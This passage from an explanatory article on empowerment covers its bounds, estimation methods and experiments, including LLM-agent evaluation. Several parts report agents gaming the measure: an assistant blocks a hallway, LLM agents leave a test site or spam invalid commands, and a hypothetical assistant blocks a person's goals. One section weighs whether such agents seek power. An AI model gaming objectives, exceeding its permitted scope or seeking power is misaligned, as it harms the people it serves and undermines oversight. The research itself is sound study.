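1. Jensen's inequality implies that an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. (For the numbers 1 and 4, the average of the logarithms is 1, and the logarithm of the average, 2.5, is 1.32.) So I ≤ log₂ Σ p(a) p(s|a) · p(s|a)/q(s).
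2. In the last fraction, replace p(s|a) by m(s), which is at least as large. For each s, what remains is m(s) multiplied by Σ p(a) p(s|a) and divided by q(s). But Σ p(a) p(s|a) is q(s), so the two cancel and leave m(s). Hence I ≤ log₂ Σ m(s).
3. This holds for every distribution p(a), including the one that attains the capacity, so 2^E ≤ Σ m(s).
4. No probability exceeds 1, and m(s) is 0 for a state that no action can bring about. So the sum is at most N.

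In a deterministic world, m(s) = 1 for every reachable state. The sum is then N, and 2^E is also N by the earlier derivation, so all three numbers are equal. They are also equal in a noisy world if every reachable state has some action that brings it about with certainty. For example, a box with two reliable buttons and a third that picks a lamp at random has 2 reachable states and 1 bit of empowerment, since its owner can ignore the third button. If even one reachable state can't be brought about with certainty, both the sum and 2^E are below N.

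| Example | Reachable states (N) | Sum of best probabilities | 2^E | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box with two reliable buttons | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Switch that fails one time in ten | 2 | 1.8 | 1.44 | 0.53 |
| Box whose right button works half the time | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| Die thrown with either hand | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Typewriter with 26 faulty keys | 26 | 13 | 13 | 3.70 |
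| Depot on an icy day | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.58 |

If somebody names one of the N reachable states at random, and the agent takes the action most likely to produce it, the agent's chance of success is the sum in the middle divided by N. The typist can hit any named letter half the time, so the sum is 26 × ½ = 13. The person with the die succeeds one time in six, so the sum is 6 × ⅙ = 1, the same as for someone with no choice.

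In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) derive the same sum for a problem in computer security. An adversary observes something connected with a secret, such as the timing of the packets that a secure connection sends at each keystroke. The adversary wants to guess some quantity that depends on the secret, perhaps a password, and the system's designer doesn't know which quantity it is. Issa and colleagues divide the adversary's chance of guessing correctly after the observation by the chance beforehand, and define maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest such ratio over all quantities the adversary might want to guess. They prove that it equals log Σ m(s), with the secret in the role of the action and the observation in the role of the sensor reading.

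So the sum also measures how much an onlooker learns about the agent's action. Someone who sees only the light can guess the position of the faulty switch correctly 90% of the time, up from 50% without seeing the light, a ratio of 1.8. The onlooker's success and the agent's control are measured by the same number because both depend on how strongly each result favours some particular action.

The sum also has a version for continuous states, which can't be counted. *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (2023) restates maximal leakage for continuous quantities, replacing the sum with an integral of the highest probability density. Suppose a robot arm drops a coin along a ten-centimetre ruler. It can choose any one-centimetre stretch, and the coin lands at a random point within that stretch. The coin can land at infinitely many points, so a count of reachable states is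 useless. The integral is 10. Empowerment is log₂ 10 bits, because the arm can choose among ten stretches that don't overlap.

When influence is weak, the sum and empowerment can differ by a large factor. If the switch fails 49% of the time, the maximal leakage is 0.0286 bits and the capacity is only 0.0003 bits, about a hundredth as much. Issa and colleagues prove that no fixed multiple of the mutual information is always at least as large as the leakage. They explain that capacity concerns messages that a receiver can reconstruct reliably, while leakage concerns any advantage in guessing, even if the guesses remain unreliable. An agent that gets only one attempt can't spread a message over many presses, so the sum of best probabilities arguably describes its position better than capacity does.

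The sum also doesn't distinguish reliable control from unreliable control. A machine with 13 perfect keys scores 13 on both measures, just like the faulty typewriter. Someone who has to produce one particular letter would pick the 13-key machine if it has that letter and the faulty typewriter if it doesn't. Choosing between them requires some idea of which letters are likely to matter, which neither measure includes.

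### A cube, three stars and what the agent knows

*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* objects to counting reachable states partly because a count includes options that nobody would want, which is also true of channel capacity. Its other objection is that a state can be reachable without anyone being able to aim at it. The paper argues that a good measure should track whether people can achieve particular states "once we set out to do so", and proposes using expected utility over many possible goals. It illustrates the problem with a Rubik's cube and a group of three stars. Both examples are good objections to the count, but they are less straightforward as tests of empowerment.

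The cube has 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 positions. *God's Number is 20*, a web page by Tomas Rokicki, Herbert Kociemba, Morley Davidson and John Dethridge, presents their 2010 proof that no position needs more than 20 turns of a face to solve. Since the stickers could be relabelled to make any position the solved one, every position is reachable from every other at a horizon of 20 turns.

A cube has no randomness. Every sequence of turns leads to exactly one position, and anyone can see the result. The empowerment of the person holding it is therefore log₂ of the number of positions, or 65.2 bits, even if that person has never managed to solve a cube. Channel capacity fails this test in exactly the same way as the count does. The person's ability to find the right actions never enters the calculation. (Solving the cube wouldn't raise empowerment either. The same turns are available everywhere,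 so every position has the same empowerment at every horizon.)

Empowerment falls only if the channel describes what the person knows. Biehl and colleagues formulate empowerment this way, replacing the true probabilities with an agent's own beliefs about the consequences of its actions. Suppose someone picks up a thoroughly scrambled cube in the dark, makes 20 turns and then switches on the light. Whichever turns they choose, they believe every position is equally likely, so the empowerment calculated from those beliefs is 0 bits.

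A beginner in a lit room is a harder case, because the beginner isn't missing any facts. Anyone who can see the cube and knows what a single turn does has enough information to work out where any sequence of 20 turns will end, so a perfect reasoner with the beginner's information would again have 65.2 bits. The beginner can't do that reasoning, and ordinary probability theory can't represent this limitation, because it assumes that anyone who knows a set of facts also knows everything that follows from them.

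One remedy is to restrict the actions to those the person could plan. *God's Number is 20* lists how many positions lie at each distance from the solved cube, with 3,502 within three turns. A beginner who can think three turns ahead would have 11.8 bits at that horizon. Someone who has memorised a method has far more, but such methods typically take over 40 turns, so a horizon of 20 would miss most of what the method makes possible. The explicit set of agents in Abel and colleagues' definition could express limits like these, but somebody would still have to decide what a given person can plan, which is a question about psychology.

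In one example, three stars orbit one another, and someone with limited energy can nudge them. Their motion is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow large over time, so small nudges can lead to a huge variety of arrangements in the distant future, even if nobody can predict which nudge leads to which. The count of reachable states rises as the world becomes more chaotic, so an agent scored on that count could inflate its score by adding chaos.

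Would empowerment rise as well? Tiomkin and colleagues analyse weak controls like these. They approximate the effect of a small action as a change that the system's dynamics magnify by some factor, and show that empowerment grows with this sensitivity. But random disturbances along the way pass through the same magnification. A version of their model with a single quantity to control makes the trade-off visible. Let G be the magnification, P the variance of the nudges, D the variance of the disturbances and M the variance of the error in observing the final state. If all of these are normally distributed, the capacity is

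E = ½ log₂ [1 + G²P / (G²D + M)]

In these examples, P = M = 1. Without disturbances, raising the magnification G from 1 to 1,000 raises empowerment from 0.5 bits to about 10 bits, so chaos inflates it. If the disturbances are as strong as the nudges (D = 1), empowerment cannot exceed 0.5 bits at any magnification. If they are typically ten times as large as the nudges (D = 100), the limit is 0.007 bits. A count of distinguishable arrangements would keep rising with G in all three cases.

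Ignorance about the starting positions has the same effect as a disturbance. If the errors in an astronomer's measurements of the three stars are much larger than the nudges, chaos magnifies both, and the empowerment calculated from the astronomer's knowledge is close to zero, even with unlimited computing power. A measure based on beliefs therefore works well for the stars, where the obstacle is missing information, but it needs an added account of limited reasoning to work for the cube.

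### An assistant that counts options

Researchers have used counts of options as objectives all the same. Relative reachability, which penalises side effects, adds up losses in the reachability of states, and in 2021 a team at Oxford and DeepMind built assistants that try to increase the number of states another agent can reach. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could help without knowing the other agent's goals. They call the agent that receives the help the leader. They define three versions of the leader's choice:

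- Discrete choice is the number of states in which the leader has some chance of being after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

All three measures depend on how the leader behaves. This matters little for discrete choice, because Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the leader might take any action but is more likely to take better ones. The two entropies are much more sensitive to behavior: a leader who strongly prefers one of five open paths has less immediate choice than one who can't decide between two bad paths.

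Franzmeyer and colleagues state that entropic choice equals empowerment in a deterministic world if the distribution over actions is the leader's own policy. But empowerment uses the distribution that gives the highest value, so in a deterministic world entropic choice is in general only a lower bound on empowerment. In a noisy world, entropic choice can exceed empowerment. For example, someone throwing a die has an entropic choice of 2.58 bits and an empowerment of 0.

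They avoided empowerment because it is harder to estimate. An assistant can estimate discrete and entropic choice by watching the leader and estimating how often each state follows another. To estimate empowerment, it would also need to know which actions the leader could take and have a simulator in which to try them.

The first experiments used small grids. In one, the leader wants an apple behind a door that stays open only while the assistant stands on a switch. In the other, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a narrow hallway, which the assistant can block. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained assistants with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and with discount rates of 0.1 and 0.7. The assistant held the door open and kept out of the hallway when trained with long horizons and the higher discount rate, but it never learned to open the door with short horizons and the lower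 rate.

With short horizons and the higher discount rate, the assistant blocked the entrance to the hallway and kept the leader from reaching the apple. A dead end offers few reachable states, so keeping the leader out scored well on the assistant's measure. Discrete and entropic choice led to the same behaviour in every setting. This is weak evidence that the difference between them is unimportant, because the grids contain almost none of the noise that would make them lead to different behaviour.

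The researchers also tried an earlier method that rewards an assistant with an estimate of empowerment. They tested horizons from 1 to 12. The assistant opened the door only at horizons 2 to 5 and left the hallway clear only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked for both tasks. They suspect that the estimate mixed in the assistant's own empowerment. An assistant rewarded whenever the leader got the apple succeeded every time.

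Counting reachable states took too much computation in larger environments, so Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice there, which is calculated directly from the leader's policy and measures how undecided the leader is about its next move. In a foraging game, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to eat it. With a partner that moved at random, the leader had 19.1% of the maximum immediate choice and collected 4.0% of the possible reward. With a cooperative partner, the figures were 55.3% and 94.3%. An assistant that maximised the leader's immediate choice learned to help about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three assistants learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, and they did this better than assistants trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because choice changes at every step, whereas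 the leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it. These are the most impressive results in the paper, but they support rewarding an assistant for the leader's immediate choice and don't test a count of reachable states.

Another experiment tested the count outside a grid. At each step, the assistant receives one unit of each of three resources and hands them out to two consumers, each of whom wants only two of the three kinds. When the assistant distributed them at random, 33.6% of the consumers' attempts to use a resource failed. An assistant trained on the consumers' actual preferences reduced this to 8.1%, and one that maximised discrete choice over three steps reduced it to 7.1%. The standard deviations were about 18 percentage points, so the difference between the two trained assistants is weak evidence that either is better.

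## Agents that maximise their own empowerment

Empowerment gives each state a number. To make it an objective, a designer rewards the agent with that number for being in the state. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ γᵗ E(sₜ), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

which is how Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, write it. The policy decides which states the agent visits, but it has no effect on the empowerment of any of them.

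This is easily confused with rewarding the agent for the mutual information between the actions it actually takes and their results. Belikov calls that quantity on-policy empowerment. It depends on how the agent behaves and cannot exceed the capacity. He uses "empowerment maximisation" to mean training a policy both to approach the capacity and to visit states where the capacity is high.

The delivery robot shows how much the choice of reward can matter. With a horizon of one step, the depot has an empowerment of 1.58 bits because three roads lead out of it, two to shops and one to the ditch. A robot rewarded with the depot's empowerment receives 1.58 bits on every visit, whichever road it takes, so it drives to a shop and back for ever. A robot rewarded with on-policy empowerment receives only the entropy of its own choices. If it picks a shop at random each time, it gets 1 bit per visit,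 for a discounted total of 5.26 bits at γ = 0.9. It can raise that total to 5.44 bits by taking the road to the ditch about one time in 43, because the added entropy outweighs the small risk of losing all future reward. It therefore eventually ends up in the ditch.

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) lists several ways an agent can use the empowerment of states to choose actions. The simplest is the greedy rule that Chen and Prokopenko write out, which looks only one step ahead. The agent can also plan further ahead, or use changes in empowerment to supplement another reward.

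### Balancing a pole with no stated task

The best-known demonstration uses the greedy method. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, simulated a one-metre, one-kilogram pole hanging from a motor. The usual task in this setup is to swing the pole up and keep it upright. The motor is too weak to lift the pole directly, because holding it horizontal takes 9.81 newton-metres and the motor supplies at most 5, so the motor must swing the pole back and forth to build up speed.

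Jung and colleagues gave their agent a model of how the pole moves, but no task. The agent could choose among five torques and held each for a fifth of a second, so three steps allowed 125 action sequences and covered 0.6 seconds. At every step, it predicted where each torque would take the pole, estimated the three-step empowerment there and applied the torque with the highest estimate.

Without noise, almost every sequence would leave the pole in a slightly different state, and empowerment would be close to log₂ 125, or 6.97 bits, nearly everywhere. Jung and colleagues therefore added random noise to the results, so that two sequences counted as different only to the extent that their results could be told apart.

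The agent swung the pole up and balanced it for the rest of the 20-second run. Its swing-up was almost as direct as that of a controller computed specifically to get the pole upright as fast as possible.

Empowerment is higher when the pole is upright because an upright pole is unstable, so small differences in torque grow and the agent can bring about more distinguishable results. Without friction, a small push held for 0.6 seconds changes the speed of an upright pole about 3.4 times as much as that of a hanging one, and its angle about 1.8 times as much. This advantage depends partly on the noise, which had the same size in every state. The effects of wind gusts during the push would also grow at the top, and might have reduced the advantage.

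The same method kept a simulated bicycle upright from a wide range of starting positions. In this model, a bicycle that leans more than 12 degrees counts as fallen and cannot move again, so its empowerment is 0. The method also brought a two-part "gymnast", which can apply force only at the hips, into a handstand on a high bar. In the gymnast task, the agent had 243 sequences of five actions to consider.

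These results are impressive, but the agents had more help than "no stated task" suggests. Jung and colleagues informally chose the shortest horizon that produced "the desired effect" in each case, and they set the noise and step length by trial and error. The gymnast also did not have to discover how to balance, because it was given a balancing action. That action works only near the handstand, so the gymnast still had to get there by itself and recognise that the action was worth using.

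In a further experiment, the agent had to learn how the pole moves while acting. It settled into good behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that was given the task explicitly, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the states, but eventually performed somewhat better at the task. The difference in speed doesn't isolate the effect of empowerment, because RMAX had to visit nearly every cell of a grid, while the empowerment agent used a smooth statistical model that generalises from a few examples.

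Jung and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent that maximises empowerment will move a pole upright even if someone wants it to stay at a slant and the motor could hold it there. They reply that balancing a pole upright is the most natural thing to do with it when nobody has specified anything else. That seems fair for poles and bicycles, where the main thing is not to fall. It doesn't help a person whose goal lies in a state with low empowerment, such as reaching a parcel at the end of a blind alley.

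Empowerment may be high in the right places for an odd reason. Jung and colleagues computed it for a simulated taxi and found that it rises near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger is aboard, near the destination. One reason it rises near the destination is that a delivery ends the episode and puts the taxi back in the middle of the map.

### A bound that a neural network can learn

None of these experiments needed more than a few hundred action sequences. With N actions and a horizon of K steps, there are Nᴷ sequences, and Mohamed and Rezende estimate that the computation required by the Arimoto–Blahut algorithm scales as Nᴷ times the square of the number of states. The number of states can also be very large. An agent that sees the world as a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible images to consider, a number with 121 digits.

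Their solution was to replace the mutual information with a lower bound that a neural network can learn. David Barber and Felix Agakov had derived the bound earlier. Suppose the agent in state s draws an action sequence a from a distribution ω(a|s) and ends up in state s′. The mutual information is

I = H(A|s) − H(A|S′, s)

The first term is easy, because the agent chose ω itself. The second is the uncertainty that remains about the sequence for someone who has seen where it led. It depends on p(a|s′, s), the probability that a was the sequence used, and finding that means summing over all the sequences. The bound avoids the sum as follows, where "avg" is the average over the sequences the agent draws and their results:

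1. By definition, H(A|S′, s) = −avg log₂ p(a|s′, s).
2. Train a network, called the decoder, to guess the sequence from the start and end states. Let q(a|s′, s) be the probability it gives to the sequence a.
3. Let D = avg log₂ [p(a|s′, s) / q(a|s′, s)]. This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the decoder's guesses from the truth. Jensen's inequality implies that it is never negative, and it is 0 only if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right.
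4. Splitting the logarithm in D gives H(A|S′, s) = −avg log₂ q(a|s′, s) − D.
5. Put this into the formula for I. The result is I = H(A|s) + avg log₂ q(a|s′, s) + D.
6. Since D is at least 0, I ≥ H(A|s) + avg log₂ q(a|s′, s).

Empowerment is at least as large as I for any ω, so the right-hand side is also a lower bound on empowerment. The agent can estimate this bound from experience. After each attempt, it has a record of where it started, what it did and where it ended up, which is all the data the decoder needs for training.

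For the box with the loose wire, the true value is 0.92 bits when someone presses both buttons equally often. For this same box, the bound varies with the decoder. A decoder that gives 90% probability to the button matching the lamp yields a bound of 0.82 bits. One that has learned nothing and always gives each button 50% yields 0, and one that gives 90% probability to the wrong button for each lamp yields −2.29 bits.

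A loose bound can distort the agent's choices because a decoder is usually more accurate in some states than in others. Suppose one state offers 3 bits and the decoder misses 1.5 of them, while another offers 2 bits and the decoder misses 0.2. The agent will prefer the second, because it compares estimates of 1.5 and 1.8 bits. If the bound fell short by the same amount everywhere, the ranking of states would not change. In effect, the agent maximises the control that the decoder can detect, which favours states where the agent has had practice and action sequences that are easy to tell apart. The last step of the complete algorithm is another source of error, because it fits a network to the estimates and the fitted value can be above or below the bound.

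Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates of empowerment with exact values in rooms with at most 400 states. The maps of estimated and exact values looked alike and peaked in the same places, which is what matters for a greedy agent. They then used the method where exact values were unavailable. An agent in a maze filling with lava built a wall to hold the lava back, and another learned to flee from a predator. When a key lay in a room with a locked door, empowerment was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, and near the door afterwards.

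### From action sequences to skills

The 2015 method now serves mainly as a baseline for newer ones. In the method of Ji and colleagues, the agent learns skills, which are policies with labels. The agent draws a label at random and follows the matching policy, reacting to what it observes on the way. A classifier predicts the label from the starting state and a later state. The bound works as before, with labels in place of action sequences, so it estimates closed-loop empowerment. A separate policy receives this estimate as its reward and learns to move to places from which the agent can carry out many distinguishable skills.

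The method separates the policy that seeks empowerment from the skills, two things that are easy to confuse. In an arena with a simulated four-legged "ant", the policy walks the ant to the middle and keeps it there, and the skills move it outward from there in all directions. With the 2015 method, the ant barely moved.

Ji and colleagues also tested their method in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, in which players can unlock 22 achievements. Their agent typically unlocked 7 or 8 per game without external reward. The best earlier result for exploration without external reward was about 5.5 after the same amount of training. The agent collected wood and saplings, made tools and avoided or killed zombies. Early in training, it built a shelter out of plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to make things.

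This only partly shows that gathering resources follows from maximising empowerment. In Crafter, the researchers measured empowerment over the agent's inventory alone, which gave the agent an obvious reason to collect things. They left out health, hunger and thirst because control over those would include the agent's ability to damage its own health. The survival skills are better evidence, because nothing in the inventory refers to zombies and the agent had to stay alive to control anything.

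The ant's behaviour also depended on which variables the designer chose. When Ji and colleagues measured empowerment over the position of a ball instead of all 42 variables, the ant went to the ball. With all 42 variables, an agent using one version of the method scored highly just by making tiny movements that the classifier could tell apart.

For robots and other systems with continuous movements, some researchers avoid learned decoders. In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026), the agent repeatedly estimates the capacity at its current state, finds the direction in which capacity rises fastest and pushes that way. The estimate treats the effects of small actions as linear and all the noise as normally distributed. A procedure called water-filling then finds the best distribution over actions by dividing a limited budget of effort among independent directions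 of movement. Most of the effort goes to directions in which actions have a strong effect compared with the noise, and none goes to very weak ones. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses the same estimate for groups of agents.

Another problem is that, in a continuous system without noise, an agent that can place an object with perfect precision has infinite empowerment. *C-STEP* (2026) adds a little noise of the same size everywhere and splits the capacity into two parts: the largest spread of results (their differential entropy) that the agent can produce from the state, and a term that depends only on the noise. This term is the same in every state, so dropping it leaves a finite measure that ranks states in the same order.

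### Measuring language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses empowerment to evaluate agents rather than to train them. A language-model agent reads text, such as a web page, and replies with an action, such as a click. Song and colleagues measure on-policy empowerment, which is the mutual information between the agent's actions and later states under the policy it follows. A low score can therefore mean either that the situation offers little control or that the agent fails to use it.

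Counting states doesn't work with text because the same situation can be described in many ways. Song and colleagues convert each text into a short list of numbers that captures its meaning. They then train a network to pick out the true later observation from a set of decoys, once given the action and once without it. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the action reveals about the future. In two text-based games simple enough for exact calculation, the estimated and exact values had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94. Removing the instruction to reason before acting lowered the agents' score in one game from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

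WebArena is a set of realistic websites for testing agents. In a comparison there of four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and o3, agents with higher empowerment also earned more reward on three of the four sites, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Empowerment and reward were unrelated on the shopping site, perhaps because the difficulty there was reasoning about prices rather than navigating. The correlation across all four sites was only 0.39.

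In the exceptions, high empowerment scores did not come from doing the tasks well. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, left the test version of Reddit for outside websites in 40% of its attempts. It failed its tasks but scored well on empowerment because it was controlling where it went. In a test of customer-service agents, the smallest model had the highest empowerment score on retail tasks because it kept inventing invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message. An agent trained to maximise this measure could presumably learn to do the same. Song and colleagues suggest such training as future work.

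Song and colleagues also changed one site so that agents had to find a password on a hidden page and log in. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but this estimate can.) A monitor could perhaps use such jumps to notice when an agent gains access to something important. They caution that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is seeking power.

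### Do such agents seek power?

An agent that maximises its own empowerment seeks control by definition, at least over whatever its sensors cover. In the experiments, which used small worlds, this included collecting materials, staying alive and killing enemies. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues much more broadly that an ideal reward-maximising agent also maximises empowerment, so it would seek power for its own sake as well as for the reward that power brings.

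Their starting point is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its probability and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. A variant called Self-AIXI learns by predicting its own actions with a weighted mixture of policies, ζ. The argument has three steps:

1. Earlier work proved that, under suitable conditions, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. Hayashi and Takahashi take this to mean that the divergence between ζ and the optimal policy π* shrinks to 0.
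2. They treat ζ as the decoder in the variational bound and π* as the true distribution that the decoder is trying to match. The bound then equals the mutual information minus the divergence between π* and ζ.
3. As the agent learns, the divergence shrinks and the bound rises. They conclude that the agent maximises empowerment.

The paper reports no experiments. It assumes that the agent gives the true environment a nonzero probability from the start, has unlimited memory and computing power, and can approximate empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi state these assumptions, and idealisation is normal in this kind of theory.

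The bigger problem is the third step. A shrinking divergence brings the bound closer to the true value, but it doesn't necessarily move the agent to states where the true value is high. For example, suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the ditch. Once it knows its world, its optimal policy is to drive into the ditch and stay there. It can learn to predict its own actions perfectly, so the divergence is 0 and the bound is exact, but its empowerment is also 0.

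Hayashi and Takahashi support the claim about power with an example in which an agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and a region with few, and the short-term reward is the same in both. An agent that seeks empowerment does prefer the first region, but they assume the drive for empowerment that the argument was supposed to establish. Reward-maximising agents may still seek power as a means to reward, as Turner and colleagues argue on separate grounds.

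Maximising empowerment may not lead to unlimited power-seeking, because empowerment has an upper limit. With N actions and a horizon of K steps, it can't exceed K log₂ N bits, however much of the world the agent controls. Belikov describes an agent that fills a notebook with random symbols. If the notebook records every action, empowerment is at this limit wherever the agent is, as with Salge and colleagues' agent that senses its own past actions. Belikov's agent would still have reason to stay alive and protect its notebook, but more money or influence could not raise its empowerment unless they gave it new actions.

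Belikov expects agents with objectives of this kind to get stuck on any toy that is easy to control and has many settings. To prevent this, he proposes giving them a limited supply of energy, so that a low battery makes their actions unreliable and lowers their empowerment. They would then have to leave the toy regularly to recharge. He has proposed experiments to test whether this works.

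## What empowerment leaves out

An agent that gets stuck on an easily controlled toy has a high empowerment score but does little with it. This can happen even in a world without randomness that the agent can fully observe, because empowerment ignores how choices at different times combine and whether any of the options are worth having.

### Staying, passing through and coming back

The objection about time comes from Turner and colleagues, who compare several measures of power in an appendix and prefer their own, an average of attainable utility over many goals. They start with reachability. Suppose a robot at a junction in a car park can enter a left or right bay and stay there indefinitely. In a second car park, the robot can stay in the left bay for only one step before it has to move to the right bay, which it can never leave.

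In both car parks, the robot can reach either bay in one step. Counting reachable states therefore gives them the same score, even if each state is discounted by the time it takes to reach. But only the first car park lets the robot stay on the left. If each bay's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a robot that knows the rewards can average 2/3 per step in the long run in the first car park and 1/2 in the second.

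This counterexample works less well against empowerment, which depends on where the agent can be after exactly n steps. At a horizon of one step, both car parks have an empowerment of 1 bit. At any longer horizon, the first still has 1 bit, but the second has 0 because the robot there must end up on the right.

Measuring empowerment at one exact moment causes a different problem. Without the ditch, the delivery robot only ever drives between the depot and the two shops. From the depot, it can be at either shop after one step, which gives 1 bit. After two steps it is certainly back at the depot, which gives 0 bits, and after three it again has 1 bit. The value keeps alternating as the horizon grows, so it has no long-run limit. From a shop the pattern is reversed, so adding one step to the horizon changes which place ranks higher. By contrast, with random rewards for the three places, the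 best long-run average reward is 7/12 per step wherever the robot starts.

Turner and colleagues also object that the horizon is arbitrary and unrelated to the agent's discount rate. Averaging over all horizons would answer both objections. If each extra step multiplies a horizon's weight by γ = 0.9, the depot scores 0.53 bits and a shop 0.47, and both approach 0.5 as γ approaches 1. Averaging needs no goals and seems a reasonable improvement on picking one horizon by trial and error.

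### Set menus and free choice

Another of their counterexamples holds under any averaging over horizons. A simplified version is a two-course meal in which the first course is a or b and the second is c or d. In the coupled restaurant, a diner who chooses a gets c, and one who chooses b gets d. In the free restaurant, the diner can combine either first course with either second.

In both restaurants, the diner can have a or b on the table after one step and c or d after two, so empowerment is 1 bit at each of these horizons. If the meal stops there and the last plate stays on the table, the two restaurants have the same empowerment at every longer horizon too. But a diner who likes only a and d can have both in the free restaurant and only one of them in the coupled restaurant.

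To see how much this matters on average, suppose each dish is worth an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the total is the sum of the two courses' values, without discounting. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. In the free restaurant, the diner picks the better dish at each course, so the best expected total is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3.

In the coupled restaurant, the diner gets the larger of two sums, a + c or b + d:

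1. The chance that the sum of two such numbers is at most t is F(t) = t²/2 for t between 0 and 1, and F(t) = 1 − (2 − t)²/2 for t between 1 and 2.
2. The two sums are independent, so the chance that both are at most t is F(t)².
3. The average of a quantity that lies between 0 and 2 is 2 minus the area under its cumulative probability curve. The area under F(t)² is 1/20 from 0 to 1 and 43/60 from 1 to 2, or 23/30 altogether.
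4. The best expected total is therefore 2 − 23/30 = 37/30.

A diner with no choice would expect a total of 1. The coupled restaurant raises this by 7/30 and the free restaurant by 10/30, so free choice adds over 40% more than the choice between set menus does.

Turner and colleagues themselves suggest fixing this by measuring the channel from the agent's actions to the whole trajectory of states. The coupled restaurant has two possible trajectories, and the free one has four.

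| | Coupled | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment at one step (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Empowerment at two steps (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Capacity to whole trajectories (bits) | 1 | 2 |
| Best expected total | 37/30 ≈ 1.23 | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 |

Letting the agent react to what it observes doesn't have the same effect. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, add feedback but still score only the final state. Their main example is a narrow bridge in a gusty wind. Under the older measure, empowerment dips on the bridge, so an agent that moves towards higher empowerment never crosses to the open ground beyond. With feedback, empowerment rises all the way across. In worlds without randomness, however, their measure equals the older one, so it gives both restaurants 1 bit.

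The version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use for people does cover the whole trajectory, and it gives the free restaurant 2 bits. But counting trajectories can give the same score to situations with different expected rewards. Someone who can switch a lamp on or off at each of ten steps can produce 1,024 patterns, which is 10 bits. A traveller at a crossroads with 1,024 roads, each leading to a different town where the traveller then stays, also has 10 bits. If each state has a random reward, the person with the lamp can expect a total of 6.67 over ten steps and the traveller 9.99.

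Turner and colleagues propose counting only trajectories that come from stationary policies, which always treat the same state in the same way. If the policies are also deterministic, a lamp that starts off has three trajectories: it stays off, it goes on and stays on, or it changes at every step. That is 1.58 bits, while the traveller keeps all 10. The condition isn't obviously right for every purpose, since a person who wants to signal in Morse code needs all 1,024 patterns. Whether on-off-on and on-on-off are meaningfully different options depends on what somebody might want from a lamp.

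### Options that nobody wants

*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* takes this point much further. Suppose you can choose between tea and coffee, and somebody gives you a million new ways to make yourself suffer. Your empowerment rises from 1 bit to 19.9 bits, but it would be odd to call you better placed, because you don't intend to use any of the new options. Offering you astronomically many ways to rearrange the grains of sand in a desert would also inflate the score.

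Empowerment doesn't account for how good or bad the outcomes are. It is calculated from mutual information, a sum over actions and outcomes in which each term contains only probabilities, so renaming the outcomes doesn't change the total. A box with one button for tea and one for coffee therefore gives an agent the same empowerment as a box whose buttons deliver two kinds of electric shock.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite an observation by Siddharth Reddy and co-authors that randomly rearranging an interface's keys also leaves the information from key presses to results unchanged. The user could learn the new layout, so empowerment arguably still measures what the user could do. The measure is harder to defend when the outcomes themselves get worse.

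Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also construct a case in which an assistant has to choose between useful help and worthless options. A person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can clear the way to the goals, so that the person can reach any of them with certainty, or it can block the goals and unlock a board of seven unrelated switches. If it unlocks the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step.

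The board offers eight choices at each of three steps, so the person's empowerment over whole trajectories is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. With help, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none, which makes 13 trajectories and 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment therefore unlocks the board, and the person's chance of reaching any goal is 0. Adding switches or time would widen the gap between the two empowerment values without limit.

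Empowerment is still lower with the assistant when it is measured over final states. In three steps without help, the person can reach any of the 64 arrangements with at most three switches flipped, which is 6 bits. With help, the person can end at one of the four goals or at none, which is five outcomes, or 2.32 bits.

### Economists on counting options

Economists have argued about the same problem since around 1990, in the form of a question about menus. A menu here is any set of options from which a person can choose, such as jobs, and the question is which of two menus offers more freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

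- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers any choice.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either of those options alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing an option that both contain, doesn't change how they compare.

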